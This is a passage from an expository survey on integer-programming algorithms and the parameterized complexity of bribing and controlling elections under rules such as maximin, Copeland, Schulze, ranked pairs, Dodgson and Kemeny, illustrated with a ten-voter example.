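Each slice is a problem with one variable fewer, and the algorithm repeats the process on each slice until only one variable is left. In the plane, fixing x − y leaves only y to choose, between two limits. In the delegate example, no slices remain because the nearest grid lines, at u = 1.67 and u = −1.67, lie outside the larger circle, which has a radius of 1.42. Therefore c cannot win.

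The algorithm stops at the first solution it finds, which can use more delegates than necessary. Suppose instead that three voters choose acb and two choose cab, so that a has 8 points, c has 7 and b has none. Now x − y can equal 1. Rounding the centre of the strip gives a solution such as 501 bca delegates and 500 acb delegates, although a single bca delegate is enough. To find the attack with the fewest delegates, the chair adds an upper limit on x + y and uses binary search to find the smallest limit that still allows a solution.

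Lenstra also extended the theorem to programs that mix whole-number and fractional variables, where only the number of whole-number variables has to be fixed. The method helps little when every variable is 0 or 1, as in a program with a yes-or-no variable for each voter. Lenstra suggests that it then amounts to trying every combination.

### How thin a region must be

The slicing relies on the flatness theorem, which Aleksandr Khinchin proved in 1948. If a convex region contains no whole-number point, then some whole-number combination of the variables, such as x − y, varies across the region by no more than a limit that depends only on d. According to *Exact Flatness Constant for One-Point Convex Bodies and the Discrete Isominwidth Problem* (2026), Hurkens showed that the exact limit in the plane is 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.15. At most three parallel lines therefore need checking, instead of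 the 12 in Lenstra's estimate.

Khinchin's limit for d variables was (d + 1)!. Letwin, Reis and Rothvoss (2026) lowered it to a constant times $d\sqrt{\log d}$ in *Strongly Log-Concave Measures and Lattices*. The true limit cannot be much below 2d, so little improvement is possible. Since a thin direction with few slices always exists, the exponential number in Lenstra's algorithm comes from the difficulty of finding it. LLL is fast, but the direction it gives may be far from the thinnest.

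### Running times from 1983 to 2026

Lenstra's paper gives only an XP bound, since the degree of the polynomial grows exponentially in the number of variables d. Later analyses give a running time of f(d) times a fixed polynomial in the input length, which makes integer programming FPT in d. Most work since then has tried to reduce f(d).

Regev and Haviv (2004), in *Integer Programming*, multiply the number of slices over all d levels of the recursion and get $(d^3 \cdot 2^{d(d-1)/4})^d$, which is $2^{O(d^3)}$, where $O(d^3)$ means at most a constant times $d^3$. A better choice of direction leaves about $2^{O(d)}$ slices per level and $2^{O(d^2)}$ in total. Rothvoss (2026), in *The Subspace Flatness Conjecture*, gives the same total for Lenstra's algorithm.

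Ravi Kannan's 1987 algorithm spends more time finding a good set of steps, which leaves far fewer branches at each level. Its total is $d^{O(d)}$. András Frank and Éva Tardos then showed that both Lenstra's and Kannan's algorithms can run in polynomial memory, according to *Space-Efficient Algorithm for Integer Programming with Few Constraints* (Rohwedder and Węgrzycki, 2024). Voting researchers usually quote the combined result as $d^{2.5d + o(d)}$, where $o(d)$ becomes negligible next to $d$ as $d$ grows.

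Faster algorithms remove several variables at once. For example, in three dimensions an algorithm can project the region onto a horizontal plane, list the projected grid points inside its shadow, and search the vertical line through each one. In general, it projects onto a subspace of some dimension q, and each grid point in the shadow leaves a problem with d − q variables. In a 2012 thesis, Daniel Dadush gave such an algorithm and proved a time bound of $2^{O(d)} d^d$. Dadush showed that the time would fall to $(\log d)^{O(d)}$ if there were always a subspace with a small enough shadow and an algorithm could find it quickly.

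The relevant measure is the covering radius, the smallest factor by which the region can be scaled so that copies at every grid point cover the space. Comparing the volume of a shadow with the spacing of the projected grid gives a lower bound on this radius. If the best such bound is within a factor r of the true value, the shadow leads to at most $2^{O(q)} r^q$ branches, and the whole search takes $2^{O(d)} r^d$ time. Kannan and László Lovász showed in 1988 that r never needs to exceed d, and that some regions require r to be about log d.

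Victor Reis and Thomas Rothvoss proved in 2023 that r can always be of order log³ d. Their randomised algorithm finds a subspace with r of order log⁴ d, so its running time is $2^{O(d)} (\log 2d)^{4d}$. Two papers in 2026 improved different parts of this result:

- Letwin and colleagues proved that a subspace with r of order $\log^{3/2} d$ always exists, but did not give an algorithm for finding it.
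- Augustino and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Quantum Speedups for Integer Linear Programming*, showed how to find one with r of order log² d. This halves the exponent, to $2^{O(d)} (\log 2d)^{2d}$ on an ordinary computer. Their quantum algorithm explores the same tree of subproblems in about the square root of the time, $2^{O(d)} (\log 2d)^{d}$ operations, but needs a number of qubits that is exponential in d.

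The running time is still exponential in d, and the base grows slowly with d. Friedrich Eisenbrand popularised the conjecture that $2^{O(d)}$ is possible, but Rothvoss knows of no plausible approach to proving it. Finding better subspaces would not be enough, because some regions require r to be about log d, which would still give a bound of about $(\log d)^d$.

### What the bounds mean for elections

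The bribery program with one variable for each move between preference orders has d = (m!)² variables, so d = 36 for three candidates. The bound $d^{2.5d}$ is $36^{90}$, or about $10^{140}$. A computer performing $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about $10^{122}$ seconds to perform that many steps, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. The table applies the same formula to the program sizes from the previous section, leaving out the o(d) term and the factor that depends on the input length.

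| Candidates | Adding or deleting voters, d = m! | Bribery with two lists, d = 2 · m! | Bribery with all moves, d = (m!)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{32}$ | $10^{140}$ |
| 4 | $10^{83}$ | $10^{202}$ | $10^{3975}$ |
| 5 | $10^{624}$ | $10^{1428}$ | $10^{149701}$ |

These numbers are worst-case guarantees that hold for every program with d variables, even one with coefficients chosen to make it as hard as possible. A particular election may take less time. The coefficients in a Borda program with three candidates are small numbers such as 1 and 2, and simple arithmetic was enough to solve the ten-voter bribery problem. Commercial solvers use different methods, which have no comparable guarantee but are often fast.

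How the program is written can matter more than which algorithm solves it. The last two columns are for the same bribery problem, but describing the bribery with two lists instead of all possible moves makes the bound for three candidates more than a hundred digits shorter.

Trying every possibility in the two-list program means checking at most about $n^d$ ways to fill in the lists, where n is the number of voters. This is less than $d^{2.5d}$ as long as n is below $d^{2.5}$. The guarantee from Lenstra's line of work is therefore better only above about 500 voters for three candidates, about 16,000 for four, and about 900,000 for five. Above these sizes, its advantage grows quickly.

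The newer algorithms are harder to compare at d = 36 because their bounds include a factor $2^{O(d)}$ with an unspecified constant. Without that factor, and with natural logarithms, Dadush's $d^d$ gives $10^{56}$, the 2023 bound gives $10^{91}$, and the 2026 bound for ordinary computers gives $10^{45}$. The 2023 algorithm is faster than Dadush's when d is large enough, but its bound does not show this for a three-candidate bribery.

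None of these improvements changes how the running time grows with the number of candidates, m. The number of preference orders already grows faster than exponentially in m, and d appears in the exponent of the running time, so the running time is double-exponential in m. Even an algorithm that took exactly $2^d$ steps would need about $7 \times 10^{10}$ steps for three candidates and $10^{173}$ for four. Knop and colleagues avoid this double-exponential growth by using n-fold programs instead of Lenstra's theorem. These programs have many variables arranged in small blocks.

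### Classification without a usable program

By Lenstra's theorem, a bribery or control problem is FPT in the number of candidates if it can be written as an integer program whose number of variables depends only on the number of candidates. Such a proof is of little help in solving the problem for an actual election. Lenstra wrote that the algorithms were "designed for theoretical purposes only" and expected any practical value to be limited to small numbers of variables.

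Amitabh Basu of Johns Hopkins University said of the later algorithms that "none of these algorithms are actually implemented in practice" (*Faster Integer Programming*, Communications of the ACM). In the same article, Reis listed exponential memory use and the lack of practical methods for several subroutines as obstacles. Rothvoss thought the 2023 algorithm might help with unusually difficult programs, where the variables have enormous ranges or the feasible region is extremely thin.

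Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice*, made this gap the first of nine research challenges for the field. They asked whether results based on integer programs can "be replaced by direct combinatorial (avoiding ILPs) fixed-parameter algorithms". One reason was speed. Another was that an integer program represents the election as a list of inequalities, so the proof gives little insight into why the problem is easy with few candidates. It also gives no obvious way to handle variants such as voters with individual prices.

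An integer program is sometimes faster in practice than a direct algorithm. Kemeny's rule, for example, chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots. A direct method for this takes on the order of $2^m m^2 n$ steps for m candidates and n voters. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues note that an integer program with about m² yes-or-no variables is much more efficient on practical instances, even though its theoretical running time is much worse.

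## Voting rules that need many integer programs

A solution to an integer program must satisfy all of its inequalities at once. Under many voting rules, however, a candidate can win in several ways, any one of which is enough. Examples include instant-runoff voting and several rules based on head-to-head contests. For these rules, the attacker can list the patterns of results in which the chosen candidate wins and solve one program for each. Extra on/off variables can also express the alternatives within a single program, which suits commercial solvers.

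The number of patterns must depend only on the number of candidates. Otherwise the number of programs grows with the electorate and the method is no longer FPT. Each pattern must also be detailed enough for linear inequalities to check whether the new votes fit it. For some rules it is hard to meet both requirements.

### Maximin

Under maximin, a candidate's score is the number of votes it gets in its worst head-to-head contest, and the candidate with the highest score wins. N(x, y) is the number of voters who prefer x to y. In the ten-voter election from earlier, with five abc, three bca and two cab voters, the scores are N(a, c) = 5 for a, N(b, a) = 3 for b and N(c, b) = 2 for c, so a wins.

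To make c win, a briber has to bring c's score up to at least the scores of a and b. "c scores at least 4" is an "and", since both N(c, a) and N(c, b) must be at least 4. "a scores at most 4" is an "or", since it is enough for either N(a, b) or N(a, c) to be that low. The briber therefore guesses the worst opponent w(r) of each rival r and requires

$$N(c, y) \ge N(r, w(r)) \quad \text{for every rival } r \text{ and every opponent } y \text{ of } c.$$

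Even when a guess is wrong, every solution makes c win, because N(r, w(r)) is never below r's true score. If c can win, the program with the correct guesses has a solution. With m candidates there are $(m-1)^{m-1}$ combinations of guesses, which is 4 for three candidates and 27 for four.

Suppose the briber can change two ballots in the ten-voter election. Any guess that b is a's worst opponent fails, because N(c, b) can rise only to 4 and N(a, b) cannot fall below 5. Guessing that c is the worst opponent of both a and b also fails, because N(b, c) cannot fall below 6. The only remaining guess, that c is a's worst opponent and a is b's, has a solution in which two abc voters switch to cab and c wins with a score of 4 against 3 for each rival.

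### Copeland and Llull voting

Copeland voting gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats head to head and α points for each tie, where α depends on the version of the rule. The usual version sets α = 1/2, and Ramon Llull proposed α = 1 in the thirteenth century. In the ten-voter election, a beats b, b beats c, and a ties with c, so a scores 1 + α, b scores 1, and c scores α.

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) proved in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* that bribery is NP-hard under Copeland^α voting for every α from 0 to 1. They also showed that the usual version of Copeland voting resists every standard type of constructive control, making it the first natural rule with an easily computed winner shown to do so.

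*Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* left it unclear whether a single set of inequalities could describe a Copeland winner. The halfway test that rules out a single set for instant-runoff voting gives the same answer here, at least when ties count as wins:

| Election | Ballots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 4 abc, 4 bca, 2 cab | a beats b, b beats c, c beats a; all three tie for first |
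| The reverse cycle | 4 bac, 4 acb, 2 cba | b beats a, a beats c, c beats b; all three tie for first |
| Halfway between | 2 each of abc, bca, bac, acb; 1 each of cab, cba | a and b both beat c 6–4 and tie with each other; c comes last |

The loop for Copeland voting runs over *Copeland outcome tables*, called output tables in some later papers. A table lists the result of each head-to-head contest as a win for one side, a win for the other, or a tie. With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 contests and therefore $3^{m(m-1)/2}$ tables, which is 27 for three candidates, 729 for four and 59,049 for five. A table and the value of α fix every candidate's score, so before writing any programs, the attacker can discard all tables in which the chosen candidate loses.

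For each remaining table, a program checks whether the attack can produce exactly those results. If x beats y in the table, the program contains N(x, y) ≥ N(y, x) + 1, and if they tie, it contains N(x, y) = N(y, x). The rest of the program limits the number of voters added or deleted, as it would for a scoring rule. The 1 corrects an error in the program printed by Faliszewski and colleagues, which has N(x, y) ≥ N(y, x) for a win. A tie also satisfies that inequality, so their program could accept an election that the chosen candidate loses.

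Partitioning the voters takes a double loop, with one table for each committee:

1. Choose a table for the first committee and a table for the second.
2. Read off the winners of each committee, and keep those who advance under the tie rule.
3. Hold the final among those candidates, using everyone's original ballots. If the chosen candidate does not win, go on to the next pair of tables.
4. Otherwise, solve the partition program from earlier, with $x_i$ type-i voters in the first committee and the inequalities of the two tables in place of those for the two nominees.

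In the ten-voter election, c can tie with a in a final but loses to b, so the chair wants the committees to nominate a and c. In one suitable pair of tables, a beats both rivals in the first committee and b beats c there. In the second committee, c beats both rivals and a beats b. To make c beat b in the second committee, the program includes the constraint $x_{abc} + x_{bca} - x_{cab} \ge 7$. Putting all the abc and bca voters in the first committee and the two cab voters in the second satisfies every inequality, and a and c then tie 5–5 in the final.

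With $m$ candidates, the double loop has at most $9^{m(m-1)/2}$ rounds, which is 729 for three candidates and 531,441 for four. The same loop works for other goals, because the attacker decides which tables count as a success. For example, a chair might want a particular final order of all the candidates, or no ties anywhere.

Faliszewski and colleagues also allowed ballots that are not rankings. A diner might prefer a café to fast food and a restaurant to a café, yet choose fast food over the restaurant because the restaurant is too slow. Such a ballot records one choice per pair of candidates, so there are $2^{m(m-1)/2}$ ballot types, and the programs otherwise stay the same. For candidate control, however, the hard cases remain hard with only two such voters, because two of them can together produce any outcome table.

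### Schulze voting

The Schulze method depends on the size of each head-to-head victory as well as who won. Let D(x, y) = N(x, y) − N(y, x) be the margin of x over y, which is negative if x loses. The *weighted majority graph* has an arrow from each candidate to every other candidate, labelled with the margin. The strength of a path is the smallest margin along it. Candidate c is a Schulze winner if, for every rival d, some path from c to d is at least as strong as every path from d to c.

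In the ten-voter election, D(a, b) = 4, D(b, c) = 6 and D(c, a) = 0. Candidate a has a path of strength 4 to b, and a path of strength 4 to c through b. The best paths back to a from b and c both have strength 0, so a wins.

Elections with the same outcome table can have different Schulze winners:

| Ballots | a over b | b over c | c over a | Schulze winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 abc, 3 bca, 2 cab | 3 | 5 | 1 | a |
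| 2 abc, 4 bca, 3 cab | 1 | 3 | 5 | b |

In both elections, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, but the smallest margin is between a different pair of candidates. A loop over outcome tables therefore does not have enough information. The full weighted majority graph contains that information, and a program can easily check whether an attack produces a given graph. However, the number of possible graphs grows with the number of voters, and is about $7 \times 10^{17}$ for three candidates and a million voters.

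*Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton, 2012) gives a list that falls between these two. Each pattern on it outlines a proof that a candidate c wins. The outline contains a *strong path* from c to each rival and, for every path from that rival back to c, one arrow on it that serves as its *weak link*. The proof is valid if the margin of each weak link is no larger than the smallest margin on the strong path to that rival. Since a path is at most as strong as any arrow on it, every path back is then no stronger than c's own path.

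An outline consists only of a choice of paths and arrows, without the margins, so the number of outlines depends only on the number of candidates. Each claim in an outline compares two margins, and a margin is a sum of tallies with plus and minus signs, so an integer program can check the whole outline.

Suppose a briber wants c to be a Schulze winner of the ten-voter election. One possible outline uses the direct arrow from c to a as the strong path to a, and the path from c through a to b as the strong path to b. Two paths lead from a back to c, the direct arrow and the route through b. Their weak links are a→c and b→c. Two paths also lead from b back to c, the direct arrow and the route through a, with the same two weak links. After removing repeats, this leaves four inequalities:

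| Inequality | Original ballots | After two abc voters switch to cab |
|---|---|---|
| D(c, a) ≥ D(a, c) | 0 ≥ 0 | 4 ≥ −4 |
| D(c, a) ≥ D(b, c) | 0 ≥ 6, false | 4 ≥ 2 |
| D(a, b) ≥ D(b, c) | 4 ≥ 6, false | 4 ≥ 2 |
| D(a, b) ≥ D(a, c) | 4 ≥ 0 | 4 ≥ −4 |

In terms of tallies, D(c, a) ≥ D(b, c) simplifies to

$$t_{cab} + t_{cba} \ge t_{abc} + t_{bac},$$

which was 2 ≥ 5 before the bribes and is 4 ≥ 3 after them. The program for this outline adds the usual bribery constraints and finds the two-bribe plan. One bribe cannot work under any outline. It leaves b at least 4 ahead of c and puts c at most 2 ahead of a, so every path from c to b is weaker than the direct arrow from b to c.

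The paper's outlines cover the whole set of winners. For each loser, they include a rival with a strong path to the loser and, on every path back, a weak link with a strictly smaller margin. Destructive attacks and attacks that need c to win alone use this part of the outlines.

### Ranked pairs

Nicolaus Tideman's *ranked pairs* method ranks the candidates by going through their head-to-head contests from the largest margin to the smallest. It places the winner of each contest above the loser, skipping any pair whose order already follows from earlier steps. The candidate at the top of the finished ranking wins. The rule also needs two tie-breaking orders, one for pairs with equal margins and one for candidates who tie head to head.

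In the ten-voter election, the method places b above c (margin 6) and then a above b (margin 4). This already puts a above c, so the method skips their tie and a wins. After the two abc voters switch to cab, the margins are 4 for a over b, 4 for c over a, and 2 for b over c. The first two give the order c, a, b, so the method skips the third and c wins.

For this rule, the pattern fixes who wins or ties each contest and the order in which the method considers the pairs. Together these determine the rest of the procedure, including which pairs the method skips. The integer program then checks that the new votes lead to the same sequence. In the example, suppose the tie-breaking order for equal margins is {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c}. For the method to consider the pairs in that order, the program needs D(a, b) ≥ D(c, a) and D(c, a) ≥ D(b, c), along with inequalities that make all three margins positive.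 If the tie-breaking order favoured the later of two pairs, the right-hand side of their inequality would need an extra 1.

With four candidates, confirming that a particular pair comes first takes ten such comparisons, two for each of the other five pairs, because an arrow can point either way. Hemaspaandra and colleagues note that five are enough once the pattern fixes the winner of each contest.

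The same loops handle adding, deleting and partitioning voters under both rules, and partitioning again needs a pair of patterns. For ranked pairs, the method also covers a group of voters who coordinate false ballots. This is the same as control by adding voters, with an unlimited supply of every ballot type, except that the number of voters added must equal the size of the group, so one "at most" constraint in the program becomes an equality.

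### How many programs the loop needs

The table gives upper limits on the number of patterns. The attacker can discard any in which the chosen candidate loses.

| Rule and pattern | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin, a worst opponent for each rival | 4 | 27 | 256 |
| Copeland, one outcome table | 27 | 729 | 59,049 |
| Copeland with partition of voters, two tables | 729 | 531,441 | $3.5 \times 10^9$ |
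| Ranked pairs, results and order of contests | 162 | 524,880 | $2.1 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Schulze, strong paths and weak links for one winner | 16 | 5.8 million | $2.1 \times 10^{34}$ |
| Schulze, contests ranked by margin | 351 | 3.4 million | $6.0 \times 10^{12}$ |

The Schulze outlines multiply quickly because five candidates already allow 16 paths from one candidate to another, and each path back needs its own weak link. An appendix to the paper by Hemaspaandra and colleagues describes a simpler pattern suggested by a referee. For every two arrows in the graph, it records which has the larger margin, or that they are equal. Their rough count for four candidates is $3^{66}$, about $3 \times 10^{31}$. That count ignores the symmetry D(y, x) = −D(x, y), which makes it enough to know who won each contest and how the contests rank by size, with ties allowed. This gives the last row of the table.

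Each pattern requires its own integer program, so the loop's worst-case bound is the enormous bound for one program multiplied by the number of patterns. Hemaspaandra and colleagues say that their algorithm is not suitable for practical use.

### Does ranked pairs still resist attack?

David Parkes and Lirong Xia compared ranked pairs with the Schulze method in 2012. They found that bribery, coordinated false voting and the kinds of control they studied were all NP-hard for ranked pairs. The Schulze method was less resistant, because polynomial-time algorithms can plan some of these attacks, including coordinated false voting. Parkes and Xia concluded that "there seems to be good support to adopt ranked pairs in practical applications".

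Hemaspaandra and colleagues answered that the resistance of both rules is "quite fragile", because all of these problems are FPT in the number of candidates. This weakens the case for ranked pairs when there are few candidates. With three candidates, a briber has to solve at most 162 integer programs, all with small coefficients. The comparison still stands when there are many candidates, since ranked pairs remains NP-hard to attack in ways that the Schulze method is not. Ranked pairs also keeps some of its resistance with few candidates if the ballots have different weights.

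The number of candidates is also a more useful parameter than the number of changes the attacker can make. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that adding voters, deleting voters and adding candidates under the Schulze method are all W[2]-hard when the parameter is the number of changes. W[2]-hard problems are at least as hard as W[1]-hard ones, so researchers do not expect an FPT algorithm. Choosing which candidates to delete is NP-complete for the Schulze method even if no head-to-head margin exceeds 2.

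### Coalitions and electoral thresholds

In a parliamentary election, an attacker may care about the combined seats of several parties. Many countries set an electoral threshold, the minimum share of the vote a party needs to enter parliament, and ignore votes for parties below it when distributing seats.

An electoral threshold creates the same kind of either-or condition as the voting rules above. *Bribery for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (Barr, Aumann and Kraus, 2025) gives an example with 100 voters, where 35 vote for X, 15 for Y and 50 for Z. A briber wants X and Y together to hold at least half the seats. With a threshold of 20 percent, Y's votes don't count, and the coalition gets 35 of the 85 remaining votes, or 41 percent. The briber needs either eight Z voters to switch to X, or just five voters to switch to Y, which brings Y up to the threshold.

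A loop over the $2^m$ sets of parties that clear the threshold would cover every case. Once the set A is fixed, the conditions are linear. Each party in A needs at least the threshold number of votes, every other party needs fewer, and the coalition C needs

$$\sum_{x \in C \cap A} t_x \ge \varphi \sum_{x \in A} t_x,$$

where $t_x$ is the number of votes for party x and φ is the target share. If all voters charge the same prices, this makes the bribery problem FPT in the number of parties.

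The recent papers on coalitions use other methods. When each voter has a single price, Barr and colleagues first choose which voters to bribe and then assign their new votes. Dynamic programming, which builds up the cheapest solution party by party, does this in polynomial time under plurality, even with a threshold. Under Borda, bribery with a threshold is NP-hard for every price model they consider.

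*Coalition Tactics* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) extends the plurality results to control and allows a second goal, a minimum share for a favourite party within the coalition. For swap bribery without a threshold, the algorithm tries every way of dividing the votes between the favourite party, its partners and the opposition. For each division, it solves a minimum-cost flow problem, which finds the lowest-cost way to route units through a network. This algorithm also loops over cases, but their number grows with the square of the number of voters, which is not polynomial in the length of a succinct input.

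With a threshold, the swap problem becomes NP-hard. In the proof, each coalition party needs four votes to enter parliament, and the briber can afford enough seats only by sorting voters into groups of exactly four. The proof requires many parties, so it does not contradict the loop over sets of parties.

Adding and deleting voters takes polynomial time in this model. Adding or deleting parties either never helps the attacker or is W[1]- or W[2]-hard with respect to the number of parties changed. For instance, a coalition that only wants a larger combined share can gain from a new opposition party only if there is a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 40 percent, the coalition has 40 percent of the vote, and its opponent has 60. If a new party takes 20 points from the opponent and fails to enter parliament, the coalition holds half of the votes that count. When there are few parties, the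 attacker can try every set of them, so no integer program is needed.

### Participatory budgeting

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects a city should fund. Each voter approves any number of projects. The GreedyAV rule considers projects from most to fewest approvals and funds each one that still fits in the budget. GreedyCost does the same but ranks projects by approvals per unit of cost.

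In *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules*, Schierreich and Sornat (2026) study how adding or deleting projects can change whether another project is funded. In their example, GreedyAV has a budget of 63 and spends all of it on projects costing 50, 10 and 3. If the project costing 3 drops out, another one costing 2 gets funded. The smallest number of deletions that would get a losing project funded measures how close it came, like the margin of victory in an ordinary election.

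Their FPT algorithm parameterized by the number of projects also uses no integer programs. It tries every allowed set of projects to add or delete and reruns the rule each time. Candidate control does not change the ballots, so there are no vote counts to choose with an integer program. Voter control under these rules would naturally suit the loop, with one program for each order in which the rule could consider the projects.

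The number of deleted projects is a less useful parameter. Deleting projects to stop one from winning is W[1]-hard for this parameter, even with two voters, although for any fixed number of deletions, trying every possible set takes polynomial time. The problem is also hard to approximate, since unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor of $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the best one, for m projects and any ε > 0. Schierreich and Sornat therefore recommend exact parameterized algorithms, noting that for most projects in real data the number of deletions needed rarely exceeds 10.

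## Voting rules whose winners are themselves hard to compute

For the rules covered so far, anyone can check a proposed bribery by recounting the changed ballots. Under the Dodgson, Young and Kemeny rules, finding the winner from those ballots is itself NP-hard. An integer program can still compute one candidate's score, but a briber must also know that no rival has a better score.

### Dodgson, Young and Kemeny

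Charles Dodgson's 1876 rule and Peyton Young's 1977 rule both elect the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner. A candidate's *Dodgson score* is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates on ballots that makes the candidate the Condorcet winner, and the *Young score* is the smallest number of voters whose removal does so. Under each rule, the lowest score wins. John Kemeny's rule instead scores every possible ranking of the candidates, counting one disagreement each time a ballot orders a pair of candidates differently from the ranking. The *Kemeny ranking* has the fewest disagreements, and its top candidate wins.

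The table gives the scores in the ten-voter election with five abc, three bca and two cab voters.

| Candidate | Dodgson score | Young score | Fewest disagreements with the candidate on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 10 (abc) |
| b | 3 | 5 | 14 (bac or bca) |
| c | 5 | 7 | 16 (cab) |

Candidate a beats b and ties with c, so swapping a and c on one cab ballot, or removing one bca voter, makes a the Condorcet winner. All three rules elect a.

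The Young scores here require a candidate to beat every rival outright, as in the work of Faliszewski and colleagues. Young asked only that the candidate beat or tie every rival, as *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule* by Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra points out. That definition would lower the scores to 0, 4 and 6.

### An integer program for one score

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proved in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* that it is NP-hard to tell whether a candidate has won under Dodgson's rule. They also wrote an integer program for a candidate's Dodgson score, using the fact that only moves that raise that candidate are useful.

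Let $x_{i,j}$ be the number of type-i voters on whose ballots p moves up j places, which takes j swaps each. Let $v_r$ be the number of votes p must gain against rival r, and let $e_{i,j,r}$ be 1 if that move lifts p past r and 0 otherwise. The program is:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i,j} j\,x_{i,j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{i,j} = n_i \text{ for each } i, \quad \sum_{i,j} e_{i,j,r}\,x_{i,j} \ge v_r \text{ for each } r.$$

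In the ten-voter election, c needs one more vote against a and four more against b. Leaving out ballots that stay the same, the program for c becomes:

$$\text{minimise } x_{abc,1} + 2x_{abc,2} + x_{bca,1} \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{abc,1} + x_{abc,2} + x_{bca,1} \ge 4, \quad x_{abc,2} \ge 1.$$

The minimum is 5. For example, c moves to the top of one abc ballot and up one place on three others.

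McCabe-Dansted (2010) notes in *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* that the order of the candidates below p never matters. The integer program for the Dodgson score therefore needs fewer than e · m! variables for m candidates, or at most 326 for five, so by Lenstra's theorem the score is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates. The program for deleting voters also computes the Young score if its inequalities make p the Condorcet winner. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra use such a program with binary search to find Young winners when the input gives ballots as counts.

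The LP relaxation is unusually accurate for Dodgson's rule. In a version of the rule that also accepts ties, studied by McCabe-Dansted, the relaxed score for m candidates is less than (m − 1) · (m − 1)! · e swaps below the true score, however many people vote. For five candidates this bound is 261 swaps, which is small in a national election. In 43 million simulated elections, rounding up the relaxed scores gave a different winner from Dodgson's rule only once. The NP-hardness of finding the winner is therefore a weak obstacle in practice.

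### Comparing scores after a bribery

Each integer program computes one score, so finding the winner requires solving several programs. An algorithm can instead use yes-or-no questions, checking for each candidate and each possible score whether the candidate's score is at most that number. The ten-voter election gives 60 such questions, all in NP, and the algorithm can submit them in one batch. Caragiannis and colleagues explain that the winner problems for all three rules are complete for *parallel access to NP*, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with one such batch.

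A briber has to answer a harder question, which is whether some bribery would make p's score, the smallest number of swaps p needs, no higher than any rival's. One set of T swaps that works is enough to prove that p's score is at most T, but proving that a rival's score is at least T requires ruling out every set of fewer than T swaps.

An integer program can't directly establish a lower bound on a rival's score, because the solver can choose any values that satisfy the constraints. If the program included variables for the rival's swaps, the solver could choose more swaps than necessary, which would show only that the rival's score is at most that number.

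The narrower program of Faliszewski and colleagues, which only brings p's Dodgson score down to a target T, has two phases. The variables $s_{i,j}$ describe the bribery as before. A second set, $w_{i,j}$, counts voters whose ballots then change from i to j through swaps. Let $c_{i,j}$ be the number of swaps this takes. Besides the usual bribery constraints, the program requires:

$$\sum_j s_{j,i} = \sum_j w_{i,j} \text{ for each } i, \qquad \sum_{i,j} c_{i,j}\,w_{i,j} \le T,$$

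and p must beat every rival in the final tallies $\sum_i w_{i,j}$. The equation makes the swaps start from the bribed ballots. With three candidates there are 72 variables. The version for Young's rule replaces the swaps with one removal variable per order and has 42.

The target can be misleading, as Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018), in *A Unifying Framework for Manipulation Problems*, point out, because a rival may still have a lower score. Suppose a briber can change one ballot in the ten-voter election and wants b to win. The lowest score b can reach is 2. There are 15 possible briberies, since each of the three voter types can switch to five other orders. Six of them bring b's score to 2, but only two make b a co-winner:

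| One abc voter switches to | Score of a | Score of b | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| bac | 1 | 2 | a |
| bca | 2 | 2 | a and b |
| cba | 2 | 2 | a and b |

The other three that satisfy the program bribe a cab voter, and a still wins. A solver could return any of the six.

To find a bribery that makes p actually win, Faliszewski and colleagues resort to trying every bribery and computing all the scores after each one. Like other searches of this kind, this takes polynomial time only when the number of candidates is fixed and the ballots are listed in full.

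The doubtful entry for Dodgson's rule in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* is in fact wrong, at least when ties count as wins. Knop and colleagues saw no evidence that a single set of inequalities can describe a Dodgson winner but left the possibility open. The halfway test rules it out:

| Election | Ballots | Dodgson result |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle | 6 abc, 6 bca, 6 cab | all three tie with score 4 |
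| The reverse cycle | 2 acb, 8 cba, 8 bac | b and c tie with score 2 |
| Halfway between | 3 each of abc, bca, cab; 1 acb; 4 each of cba, bac | b is the Condorcet winner and wins alone |

Candidate c wins in the first two elections but loses in the one halfway between them.

### Why Kemeny's rule is easier to bribe

Kemeny's rule also requires a comparison with every alternative, but here the alternatives are rankings, and there are only m! of them. Faliszewski and colleagues fix a ranking h with p on top and write one program for it. Let $q_{i,h}$ be the number of pairs that orders i and h rank differently, and let $t_i$ be the number of voters with order i after the bribery. The program requires:

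$$\sum_i q_{i,h}\,t_i \le \sum_i q_{i,\ell}\,t_i \quad \text{for every ranking } \ell.$$

The attacker writes one integer program for each of the (m − 1)! rankings that put p first. With five candidates, there are 24 programs, each with constraints comparing its ranking with the 119 others.

Suppose the briber wants c to win the ten-voter election under Kemeny's rule. One program tests the ranking cab. The constraint that cab has no more disagreements than abc simplifies to N(a, c) + N(b, c) ≤ N(c, a) + N(c, b), where N(x, y) is again the number of voters who prefer x to y. With the original ballots this is 13 ≤ 7, which is false. After two abc voters switch to cab it is 9 ≤ 11, which is true, and cab becomes the Kemeny ranking with 12 disagreements. One bribe is not enough for either ranking that puts c first. The ranking cab starts with 6 more disagreements than abc, and one bribe reduces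 that difference by at most 4. The ranking cba starts with 10 more, and one bribe reduces that difference by at most 6.

The same approach does not work for Dodgson's rule because the number of possible sets of swaps grows with the number of voters. The bribery also affects which swaps are available. For Kemeny's rule, by contrast, the list of rankings does not depend on the number of voters. Later work with n-fold programs extends the Kemeny result to voters with individual prices.

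### Programs with "for all"

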